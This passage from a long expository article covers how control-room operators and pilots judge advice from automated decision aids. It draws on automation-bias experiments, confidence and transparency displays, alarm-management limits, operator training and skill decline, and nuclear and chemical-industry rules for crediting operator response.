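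Adding a list of actions to the diagnosis made almost no difference to the students' speed or errors. They had spent hours learning how to handle each fault, so they presumably knew most of the listed actions once they had a diagnosis. An instruction saves time only if the operator would otherwise have to work out what to do, so it is probably more useful to novices, or to experts facing a rare problem.

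Automatic execution saved time. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, but students whose system would carry out the repair accepted the diagnosis about seven seconds sooner. They spent less time checking, and for the most complicated faults they tended to skip the tests they needed to rule out other causes. When the researchers later took the aids away, these students controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had at the start, while the other aided groups had improved.

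These students did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often than the others did. But groups of 14 are too small to rule out a difference, since even a split of nine against five would not have been statistically significant.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the systems within each experiment by how much of the work they did, and measured whether performance rose or fell with that rank, on a scale from −1 to 1. Routine performance tended to rise with more automation (0.51), while performance after the system stopped working tended to fall (−0.34). The losses were most likely where systems moved from analysing information to choosing an action, or from a diagnosis to an instruction.

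That −0.34 is for people who lost their aid and had to work by hand, not people whose aid misled them. The analysis counted following wrong advice as one sign of poor situation awareness. Situation awareness also fell with more automation, though the evidence for this was only just statistically significant. People who lose their aid at least know it has gone, but the pilots given wrong icing advice had no such warning.

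Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 experiments, doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and are essentially unpredictable. This is a serious objection to applying a number such as −0.34 to a refinery, but less so to the general pattern, which plausibly arises because people who leave a task to a system get less practice at it and look at fewer readings.

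### Looking at the data without seeing it

Showing both the diagnosis and the data lets operators check the diagnosis, but may not stop them from following a wrong one. In the spacecraft experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

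Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the system that carried out repairs. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not recall the readings correctly. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis had been right, when it had actually been much too low.

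Only one of the 11 knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, so most of these errors came from not taking in the evidence rather than from a considered decision to trust the aid. Students who had already seen the aid fail once were much less likely to make the error (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44 among those who had not).

A designer could put the expected and measured values side by side. If the diagnosis implies a nitrogen flow of 50 and the meter reads 20, a screen that shows both numbers makes the conflict hard to miss. The experiment did not test this design, but it would let the operator compare the values instead of relying on memory. It would also give the operator a reason to look again at a reading that has become routine.

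Instructions can also draw attention away from alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy found in 1994 that suggestions from a flight-planning computer narrowed people's search for other routes. Someone given one reasonable plan may never find a better one. GridOptions, the power-grid tool, offers several plans with evidence for and against each, but the list may omit the best plan and takes time to read. An operator who needs 40 seconds to consider each of five plans will spend more than three minutes on it.

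### Showing how confident the system is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time has to treat all its advice alike. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in half of cases and 45% of the time in the other half, and a pilot without it would be right 60% of the time in both. A pilot who always follows the aid will be right 70% of the time. If the display shows which kind of case the pilot is facing, the pilot can follow the aid in the first half and ignore it in the second, and will be right 77.5% of the time.

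McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Pilots who saw the display stalled significantly less often, judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

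That last result may be the most useful for people who are short of time. A pilot who sees that the system's confidence is low can start a response at once, watch how the aircraft behaves to judge whether it is working, and be ready to switch to a different one. This works only if a wrong first response leaves enough time and height for a second.

A later experiment, in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions, found no such benefit (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*), possibly because confidence information helps only when it changes what a person should do. The system labelled its advice either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. If "somewhat confident" advice is right 80% of the time and the person alone would be right 60% of the time, the person should follow the advice whichever label it has, so the label adds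 nothing. A confidence display is more useful on an icing aid that is sometimes worse than the pilot, because it can help the pilot decide when to ignore the aid.

The display also needs a confidence estimate that falls when the system becomes less reliable. Bragg and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the effect of ice from the way an aircraft was flying. In simulations of steady, level flight, the simpler version's estimate was off by more than a tenth of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.1% of the time. When the team used a different method to analyse real flights through ice, some estimates showed a larger loss of lift than expected, probably because the method did not account for turbulence. Pilots would need the displayed confidence to fall in rough air, but a system that does not model turbulence may have no basis for lowering it.

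The 77.5% in the example also depends on the pilot still being right 60% of the time when the aid performs poorly. If those cases are harder for the pilot too, who is then right only 45% of the time, ignoring the aid in those cases does not improve accuracy. A confidence display would still show that the situation is doubtful, which may be reason enough to climb out of the cloud or ask for help.

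### Explanations that make checking quicker

Researchers who study explanations for operators usually call them "transparency", meaning information about how a system reached its advice and what it expects to happen next. Most of the evidence is favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which people given more transparent advice accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. In one experiment, participants also responded faster to faults. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit, or found that people became more inclined to agree with the system whether or not it was right.

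The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to verify, which may account for these mixed results. Suppose the system recommends opening the nitrogen valve to 62%. It might explain that pump power contributed 31% to the result and tank level 22%. This could be an accurate account of the model's arithmetic, but the operator can't use it to check the recommendation. The system might instead explain that the main nitrogen flow has fallen to zero while the pump is still running. The operator can check that within seconds by looking at the flow meter and the pump.

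The displays in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the difference. In the study, 142 students had up to 60 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover the vehicle. Obstacles such as traffic changed these figures, and the system sometimes failed to account for an obstacle or got its effect wrong.

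Suppose a vehicle needs 30 minutes for a journey and traffic on its route adds 10, but the system leaves out the traffic. One version of the display showed only the final figure, here 30 minutes, so a student had to redo the sum to find the mistake. A more detailed version also showed how the system had reached the figure, with a symbol for each obstacle it had counted. A student could compare those symbols with the map and see that the traffic was missing.

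The students did half of their 120 missions with a recommendation and half without. Recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate, but also made the students worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. The additional information generally sped up decisions, but significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. The students apparently examined the figures more closely when they had to choose for themselves, but this did not lead to better choices.

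If all that matters is choosing the right vehicle, these results favour giving a recommendation with its reasons. In a control room, operators also need to notice wrong information, because it often has a lasting cause. If they make the right choice without noticing that a reading is wrong, the gauge goes unrepaired and can cause many more errors. An experiment that scores each decision separately does not measure the benefit of repairing it.

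### What explanations cost in time

Reading an explanation takes time, so whether it helps depends on the deadline. Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to check a piece of advice without help. An explanation that takes 10 seconds to read identifies the one measurement that settles the question, which takes another 20 seconds to check. An operator with two minutes saves a minute. One with 45 seconds gains much more, because they can now finish a check they otherwise couldn't. An operator with 15 seconds can't finish the check either way, and loses 10 seconds by reading the explanation.

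In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send. People with the shorter limit were less accurate and reported a higher workload. More transparent advice improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Explanations are therefore worth including even when time is short, at least if people can understand them at a glance.

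Explanations from machine-learned systems may also be untrue. Adelard describes how current AI systems reach decisions as opaque. It wants operators to be able to query a system's reasoning and data, but expects this to be quite challenging when the system uses vast amounts of data. An explanation may come from a second program that approximates the model, or from a language model describing its own answer, and neither has to match what the original model did. A fluent explanation for a bad recommendation may be worse than none, because it makes the recommendation more convincing.

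An operator in a hurry needs an explanation to be right about the plant more than about how the model reached its conclusion. If the explanation is that nitrogen flow has stopped, and the flow meter confirms it, the operator has learned something useful even if the model relied on a different reading. An engineer who wants to know where the model will fail next has to know what it actually used, and can spend a week finding out. One explanation is unlikely to serve both people, so it may help to show the operator a short, checkable one and keep a fuller record for later analysis.

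### Matching the advice to the available time

None of these experiments compared a diagnosis with an instruction under several fixed time limits, so any rule for choosing between the two involves some judgement.

| Available time | Suitable advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | One instruction, which operators have agreed in advance to follow | Collision avoidance between aircraft |
| A minute or a few | A diagnosis with the one or two readings most likely to contradict it, and an instruction if the action is easy to undo | Loss of nitrogen to a tank |
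| Tens of minutes | A diagnosis or forecast with its confidence, recent trends and supporting evidence | A coming dip in steam pressure |
| Hours or days | Several options, with the data and reasoning behind each | Staffing and airspace planning |

The times are only a guide, because the best choice depends on how they compare with the operator's checking time. A newcomer who needs ten minutes to interpret a diagnosis may be better off with an instruction, even when a veteran would do better with the diagnosis.

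The case for instructions in the top row also depends on how often they are right. If an aid gives the wrong instruction three times in ten, as the one in the icing experiment did overall, a shorter message does not make it fit for use. The designer then has to improve the aid, warn earlier so that a diagnosis becomes useful, or find protection that does not depend on the operator's judgement.

Ice usually builds up over minutes, so one flight can pass through several of these rows. Early on, a trend display can show that the aircraft needs more and more power to hold its speed, and the crew can discuss whether to leave the cloud. As the ice gets worse, the system can diagnose ice on the tailplane, so the crew know to be careful with the flaps. If the tailplane then stalls, "pull back, retract flaps" may be all they have time to read. They can judge that instruction better if they have been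 watching the evidence for it for five minutes.

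## How can operators be given enough time and skill to judge the advice?

A plant can give its operators the same advantage as a crew who have watched ice build up for five minutes. Suppose the nitrogen supply to a methanol tank fails, and the operator has 10 minutes between the first alarm and the point of danger. Noticing the alarm takes 1 minute, diagnosing the fault takes 6, sending someone to the tank to confirm it takes 8, and switching to the backup supply takes 2. That adds up to 17 minutes, so the operator would have to act without finishing the check. (All the figures are invented.)

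Engineers could make the warning come 5 minutes earlier, build a display that cuts diagnosis to 2 minutes, or fit an independent sensor that cuts confirmation to 1 minute.

| Change | Minutes needed | Minutes available | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 10 | −7 |
| Earlier warning | 17 | 15 | −2 |
| Better display | 13 | 10 | −3 |
| Independent sensor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Warning and display | 13 | 15 | 2 |
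| Display and sensor | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Warning and sensor | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| All three | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The sensor helps most because it shortens the longest step, but by itself it leaves no margin for a slightly slow operator. It needs its own connection to the tank, and technicians have to calibrate it. When it disagrees with the original gauge, the operator also needs a way to tell which one is wrong.

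A change of routine would cost less than any of these. If the operator sends someone to the tank at once and works on the diagnosis in the meantime, the two steps take 8 minutes instead of 14, and the total falls to 11 minutes. Some of the walks to the tank will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Earlier warnings

The simplest way to get an earlier warning is to raise the alarm limit. Suppose the tank's pressure is normally 35 millibars, the danger begins at 10, and the pressure falls by 1 millibar a minute once the nitrogen stops. An alarm at 20 gives the operator 10 minutes, and an alarm at 25 gives 15. But if ordinary fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 millibars, the pressure is below 20 about 0.13% of the time and below 25 about 2.3% of the time. With one reading a minute, that is roughly 2 false alarms a day at the lower limit and 33 at the higher one. A forecaster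 that also uses the nitrogen flow might give the same five extra minutes with fewer false alarms.

A system can also warn that its own advice may soon fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to build programs that do this for a simulated power grid. The programs ran the grid themselves, choosing from more than 70,000 switching actions, while an "opponent" disconnected a line about once a day. When a program had low confidence in its actions, it could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid so that a human operator could take over.

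An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem. The organisers also modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, so a program with no points left had to wait about 16 hours to raise another alarm.

The winning program kept the grid running through 16 of 24 simulated weeks. It gave a valid alarm 20 to 45 minutes before five of its eight blackouts. Its best alarm for the other three came only 10 minutes ahead, too late to count. Late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which nobody could have predicted.

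The program averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it ran. Most did not come shortly before a blackout, although the program may have prevented some blackouts. An operator who spent 35 minutes on every alarm would average about 22 minutes a day, which seems little time to give up for a chance to prevent five blackouts.

No human operators took part, so the competition cannot show whether 35 minutes is enough. That may be too little time if the program has already rearranged the grid. In one scenario the runner-up made a long series of switching changes before it failed, and an operator taking over would have had to understand an unfamiliar network before acting.

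Marot and colleagues also found that a better controller's failures can be harder to predict. They tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with a program that took no action, but in only 10 when paired with a program that tried to solve problems. Simulating the loss of further lines raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active program could solve the simple problems, so the failures that remained had more complicated causes. If this holds for advisory systems in general, operators will get less warning of a system's mistakes as the system improves.

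### Fewer alarms, in a better order

An early warning is little use if the operator is busy with thirty others. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. Events that require no response should therefore not trigger an alarm.

The two standard references on the number of alarms are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, compiles the limits from both.

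| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

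The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. These figures come from the third edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*. The fourth edition was published in 2024.

The 275 alarms in 11 minutes at Milford Haven came at 25 times the rate allowed by the ten-minute limit. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of investigators at Esso counting 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, where the target average would allow 72. The target is achievable, though. A survey of refineries and petrochemical plants, published about twenty years ago, found that roughly a third of 37 consoles met it during normal operation.

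Operators may not have time to check every alarm, even in a plant that stays within the limits. Ten alarms in ten minutes leave one minute for each, but checking the tank alarm takes 3 minutes even with the better display and the extra sensor. At that rate, the operator could check about three of the ten, so the order in which they appear matters a great deal, as it did in the CISC experiment's alarm flood.

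A team decides which alarms to keep and how to rank them by reviewing each one and recording its purpose and the response it requires. The IChemE Safety Centre calls a full review very resource-intensive. If a plant has 4,000 alarms and a team of five spends ten minutes on each, the review takes about 3,300 person-hours, or roughly two people working for a year. The centre suggests that an existing plant may be able to start with "bad actors", the few alarms that sound often and needlessly. But if the priorities are badly wrong, correcting them one alarm at a time can make matters worse.

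Removing or hiding alarms can also make operators miss real faults. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Suppose they shelve 20 alarms on every eight-hour shift, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per shift of being the first sign of a real fault. They would hide about 11 real warnings a year. Shelving may still be worthwhile, since the same operators might miss more than 11 if the nuisance alarms kept sounding, but plant staff should check whether another alarm would reveal each fault.

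Rules that hide alarms automatically can fail in a worse way, because the fault that sets off an alarm may also trigger the rule that hides it. Something similar happened on Line 6B, where the rupture produced signs of column separation that led staff to discount the leak alarms. Before adopting such a rule, engineers should check whether the fault could trigger it.

### Displays that show what the plant can and cannot do

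Designers usually choose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, point out that this method cannot work for faults nobody has thought of. They cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which operators made the errors that caused accidents when they faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated.

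Their alternative is to show the relationships that hold whenever the plant is working properly, which they call constraints. Some come from physics and others from the plant's purpose. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see them can notice that something is wrong even if no designer foresaw the fault.

To find the constraints, a designer describes the plant at several levels. For the methanol tank, they might be as follows:

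| Level | In the methanol tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply methanol without letting air in |
| Flows of mass and energy | Nitrogen must fill the space that the methanol leaves |
| General functions | Pumping, and keeping the tank under pressure |
| Components | Pump, nitrogen valve, backup supply |
| Appearance and location | Where each of these is and what it looks like |

Operators can move up the levels to see why a component matters, and down to see how the plant achieves a purpose. The display should make these links visible. For example, it could show methanol leaving and nitrogen entering as two bars that are the same height when the flows match. If the pump draws out 10 cubic metres an hour and only 4 cubic metres of nitrogen come in, the operator sees the gap at once, without having to find two numbers on different screens and subtract them. This kind of display could plausibly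 cut diagnosis from 6 minutes to 2.

A broken constraint shows that there is a fault, but not always which fault. Enbridge's staff, for example, could have attributed a gap between two bars to column separation, as they did with the leak alarms.

### An air traffic display

In air traffic control, researchers have applied the idea in a "solution space diagram". It shows the headings and speeds available to a chosen aircraft, and marks those that would bring it too close to another. Each neighbouring aircraft adds a triangle of forbidden combinations. If the required separation is 5 nautical miles and the neighbour is *d* miles away, the angle between the triangle's centre line and each side is:

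*θ = arcsin(5/d)*

A solution space diagram shows each surrounding aircraft as a triangle covering the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict with it. The triangle's half-angle is 30° for an aircraft 10 miles away but only about 6° at 50 miles, so nearby aircraft rule out many more options than distant ones. The controller can check a recommendation by seeing whether the new heading and speed fall inside a triangle, rather than projecting the paths of several aircraft mentally. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the control centre in Maastricht introduced a display based on the same concept in 2024.

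One experiment tested whether the diagram helps people catch wrong advice. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation in simulated traffic. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four recommendations wrong. All participants had the diagram, and half could also click a triangle to highlight the aircraft responsible for it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

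In complex traffic, participants with the highlighting identified the faulty aircraft significantly more often, but they did not reject significantly more wrong recommendations. Both groups accepted many wrong recommendations, partly because accepting one was a quick way to gain manual control of an aircraft, which many participants wanted. In simpler traffic with a fault, participants with the highlighting took longer to respond. The experiment had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

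The diagram can also mislead, because its triangles were based on the faulty broadcasts. A misplaced triangle can leave a gap that looks safe but leads to a conflict. Participants could discover this because the radar screen showed the aircraft's position from a separate source. The diagram speeds up checking, but an independent check still requires a separate source of data.

These displays have other drawbacks. People need training to read them, and the displays can become cluttered, as professional controllers warned about a similar display for aircraft approaching Amsterdam. Training with them also doesn't necessarily make people more skilled. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, 16 students learned either with such a display or by instruction, and then controlled traffic on an ordinary radar screen. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups.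 Those who had learned with the display seemed to reflect more, which sometimes helped them solve new kinds of conflict but also delayed their actions.

### What went wrong in the CISC control room

Smaller features of a screen can also delay an operator by minutes. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes mistakes made during the CISC trials. One participant who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue. The designers had already changed the shutdown button's colour after an earlier mix-up.

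Other participants opened the wrong procedure because they misidentified an alarm's name. Amazu and colleagues recommend using the same words on the display and in the procedures, and having the system open the right procedure when an operator double-clicks an alarm. They also found that some instructions did not specify how long to wait for an action to take effect. Participants who could not tell whether their action was working often concluded that it had failed and tried something else, sometimes wrongly. An instruction to watch the pressure for three minutes, followed by a message confirming that it has recovered, would prevent some of this.

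Several people did not notice the AI's recommendations at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the written procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that the system not show its suggestions immediately, and that operators rely on their own judgement first and ask for help if they need it. This would give operators practice and an opinion of their own to compare with the advice. But it would also use up some of the available time, and in the same trials people with the AI reacted faster to the two simpler faults. Holding back the suggestion seems sensible when the operator has half an hour, but hard to justify for the tank, where the operator has 10 minutes. The researchers based this recommendation on watching participants, mostly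 students, and did not test it against showing the advice at once.

They also recommend retraining operators after every update, especially one that changes the terms on the screen. If engineers update a machine-learned system every month, retraining could become the largest cost.

### Trying the advice in a simulation

An operator who can't judge a recommendation directly may be able to simulate the result of following it. This works only if the simulation finishes in time, and simulation times vary widely. Zou and colleagues' program finds a conflict-free route for an aircraft in 3.69 milliseconds on average, so a controller could try several ideas in a row without a noticeable wait, but the program has not yet been tested with controllers.

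In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) used a much slower simulation. A language model turned an operator's request into candidate plans for four virtual lines where robots sort surgical instruments. A "digital twin", a simulation of the lines and their current state, then tested the plans, and a person decided whether to adopt one. The simulation step took 164 seconds on average, which would fit within the tank's original 10 minutes, but the whole process took 608 seconds, which would not. Ko and Lin consider the process better suited to changes that people can plan in advance.

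The simulation correctly ruled out some plans that would have missed their production targets, but it could not check whether a plan matched the operator's request. One request was to give priority to instruments other than scissors, but the language model turned this into first come, first served, so the simulation tested the wrong plan. The model's structured outputs always had the right format, yet 13 of the 27 cases checked for meaning failed. An operator therefore needs to see the plan in plain words before looking at the simulated result.

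A simulation also starts from the plant's current readings, so it is not an independent check on them. In the tank example, it could replace part of the 6 minutes of diagnosis but not the extra sensor.

### Training with an aid that sometimes fails

More time helps only if operators use it to check the advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a way to encourage checking in a laboratory version of a control room, with 24 people and an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers gave some participants only a warning that the aid could fail, and let the others see it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, although many checks were still incomplete. The later spacecraft experiment found a similar benefit from seeing the aid fail.

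The wider evidence is less encouraging. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 2010 review which found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, even among experts. The findings are compatible, since training can reduce a bias without removing it. It is unclear how long the effect of training lasts if the real system then works correctly for a year.

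Training of this kind can make operators too suspicious. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time, and an operator catches 60% of its errors, wrongly rejects 0.2% of its right advice, and finds the correct action for 80% of the errors they catch. In 10,000 decisions, the operator corrects 48 errors and introduces about 20. If training raises the share of errors caught to 80% but also raises wrong rejections to 1%, the operator corrects 64 errors and introduces 99. The training is then worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Trainers can limit this by including plenty of sessions in which the system is right and by scoring operators on both kinds of mistake.

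### Practice without the aid

An operator who always has help may lose the ability to work without it. The clearest sign of this comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Gan and Gan describe. In procedures done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort may explain part of the fall. Pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than they keep the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Judging advice presumably depends more on thinking skills.

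Some regulators already require recent practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. These operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But counting shifts does not show what an operator practised. Someone who followed an advisory system's recommendations through seven quiet shifts may have practised very little diagnosis.

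Gan and Gan use an economic model to show why an organisation might deliberately let skill decline. While an automated checker works well, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so paying for practice looks less worthwhile. In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest checker. But the organisation with the best checker stops all routine practice. When the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the weakest checker.

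Even if every interruption were too short for retraining to help, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. An organisation that counts all errors equally could therefore reasonably cut practice. In a control room, cutting practice could be a very bad decision, because the aid is most likely to fail in the unusual conditions where errors do the most harm. These percentages come from a model with assumed costs, not from observed workplaces.

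Retraining after the aid fails may come too late. If people lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, skill will fall for three months before the training helps. An organisation that must never drop below a required skill level has to start about 37% above that level, because 1/0.9³ is 1.372.

In the tank example, an operator who has lost skill could run out of time. If the new display fails but the earlier warning and the extra sensor still work, a practised operator needs 10 of the 15 minutes, including 6 for diagnosis. An operator who has not diagnosed such a fault unaided for two years might take 12 minutes to diagnose it, and would then need 16 minutes in total.

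Practice is easy to cut because managers can see how much time it takes but usually can't see its benefit. At a plant with 40 operators, one simulator day each per quarter takes 160 working days a year, or most of a full-time job. If the plant cancels the sessions, nothing may go wrong for years, and regulators may not notice. The US Federal Aviation Administration had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that it was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

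Having operators practise on the live plant would save simulator time but expose the plant to more mistakes, so it suits only decisions that are easy to reverse. Simulators avoid that danger but reproduce only the faults programmed into them.

Gan and Gan propose measuring operators' skill with detection tests. A plant could put known errors into simulator sessions, with the aid on and with it off, and count how many errors the operators catch and how often they reject correct advice. The sessions would also give operators practice. With 20 planted errors, the plant could measure one operator's detection rate only to within about 20 percentage points, but that is enough to identify someone who has lost most of the skill. Pooling the results of all 40 operators would narrow the margin to about 3 points, so the plant could see an overall decline before it needed anyone to work without the aid.

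## When should safety not depend on the operator's judgement?

In the tank example, an operator with the earlier warning, the better display and the extra sensor has 15 minutes and needs only 6. If the tank were part of a new nuclear reactor in Britain, its designers would normally still have to assume that the operator does nothing for the first half hour. Several industries have rules about when a design may rely on an operator, and these rules make no exception for operators with AI advice.

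### The first 30 minutes

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, and then to work without human help for about the first 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, gives the example of a cooling water supply large enough that nobody has to start anything by hand early on.

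ONR counts 30 minutes from when the control room first shows the operators that a safety system is needed. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the fault. If the instruments take four minutes to detect the fault, the operators have 26 minutes under the European version and 30 under ONR's.

After that, the safety case (the written argument that a plant is safe) may count on an operator whose action will finish in time. With all times measured from the first indication, the condition is:

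*max(30, thinking time) + acting time < deadline*

Thinking time covers noticing, diagnosing and planning. The deadline is the latest the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. Suppose a real operator would take 12 minutes to think and 5 to act, finishing after 17 minutes, but the safety case has to be based on 35. If the deadline is 25 minutes, the plant needs an automatic system, even though the operator would usually finish with 8 minutes to spare.

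The figure reflects the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event starts, when they are under stress, have many alarms to read and do not yet understand the situation. ONR states that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. A fixed number also makes it hard for designers to justify a shorter time. Without one, a designer could assume that operators diagnose every fault in three minutes, and nobody would discover the mistake until the first confusing fault occurred.

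Under this principle, operators can still start a safety system by hand before it starts automatically, and they can step in if it fails. But they should not be able to switch it off while the protection signal that triggers it is still active.

ONR accepts shorter times where there is little to decide. For example, a crane driver is already in control of the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. For an action outside the control room, ONR requires the safety case to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus the time to call someone, get them there and do the work. For the tank, the 8-minute walk and 2-minute switch to the backup supply bring the total to at least 40 minutes.

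The 30-minute design principle is not absolute. Operators can justify exceptions for existing plants, or argue that 30 minutes is unnecessary for simpler facilities. ONR has published a new edition of the underlying principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), for consultation.

### Counting the operator as a layer of protection

The chemical industry more often puts a number on the operator. In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails:

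*accidents per year = initiating events per year × P₁ × P₂ × …*

An operator's response to an alarm can be a safeguard. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* gives the usual assumed failure probability as 0.1, so the operator is expected to fail to prevent the harm one time in ten.

An operator's response to an alarm counts as a layer of protection only under certain conditions. Teaching slides from Purdue University require an alarm that alerts the operator, a post that is always staffed, training and procedures for the response, and about 20 minutes before conditions become hazardous. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives a typical minimum of 10 to 15 minutes for a response from the control room. Under the guide, an operator who is busy unloading a tanker may not count as available.

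An alarm's independence from the cause of a failure can matter more than the time it gives the operator to respond. Process Improvement Institute (2026), another consultancy, analyzes a vaporizer that draws liquid from a group of storage tanks. An operator who misses a low level may fail to switch tanks in time. The analysis does not count the ordinary low-level alarm as a safeguard, even though it is inspected yearly, because the level reading is part of the cause. It treats an alarm from a separate level transmitter as a possible safeguard because that alarm leaves more than 60 minutes to switch tanks.

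Suppose the nitrogen supply to the methanol tank fails once every five years (0.2 times a year). An automatic trip stops the pump when the pressure gets too low, but fails one time in 100.

| Protection | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trip alone | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 500 years |
| Trip, plus an independent alarm response | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| Trip, plus an alarm that shares its gauge | 0.2 × 0.0055 = 0.0011 | About 900 years |

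In the last row, the shared gauge causes half of the trip's failures, and in those cases the alarm stays silent too. The operator can help only with the other half. If the company tolerates one such accident in 1,000 years, the plant passes only with an independent alarm. In the original example, the alarm gave the operator only 10 minutes, so by Purdue's standard the plant could not take the credit at all.

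The 0.1 probability of operator failure is an average. Process Improvement Institute (2011) notes that the required action is usually simple, but operators nearly always have other tasks under way, and nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in when the alarm sounds. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* lists alarm floods and nuisance alarms among the problems to consider. In a flood like the one at Milford Haven, operators would presumably fail far more often than one time in ten.

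### Does AI advice earn any credit?

Adding an AI adviser to an alarm does not give a plant a second human safeguard, because both messages go to the same person and Purdue's slides allow credit for the operator only once. The advice can only change how often that person fails.

As an example with invented numbers, an operator might fail 3% of the time when the advice is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the operator fails in about 10% of cases (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 70%), which is just low enough to keep the usual credit. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, the operator fails in about 30% of cases, and the accident frequency for the tank with the independent alarm triples.

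The second figure may be the relevant one, because safeguards operate in unusual conditions, where learned models tend to be weakest. An accuracy of 99% in normal running is therefore weak evidence of how much credit the operator should get.

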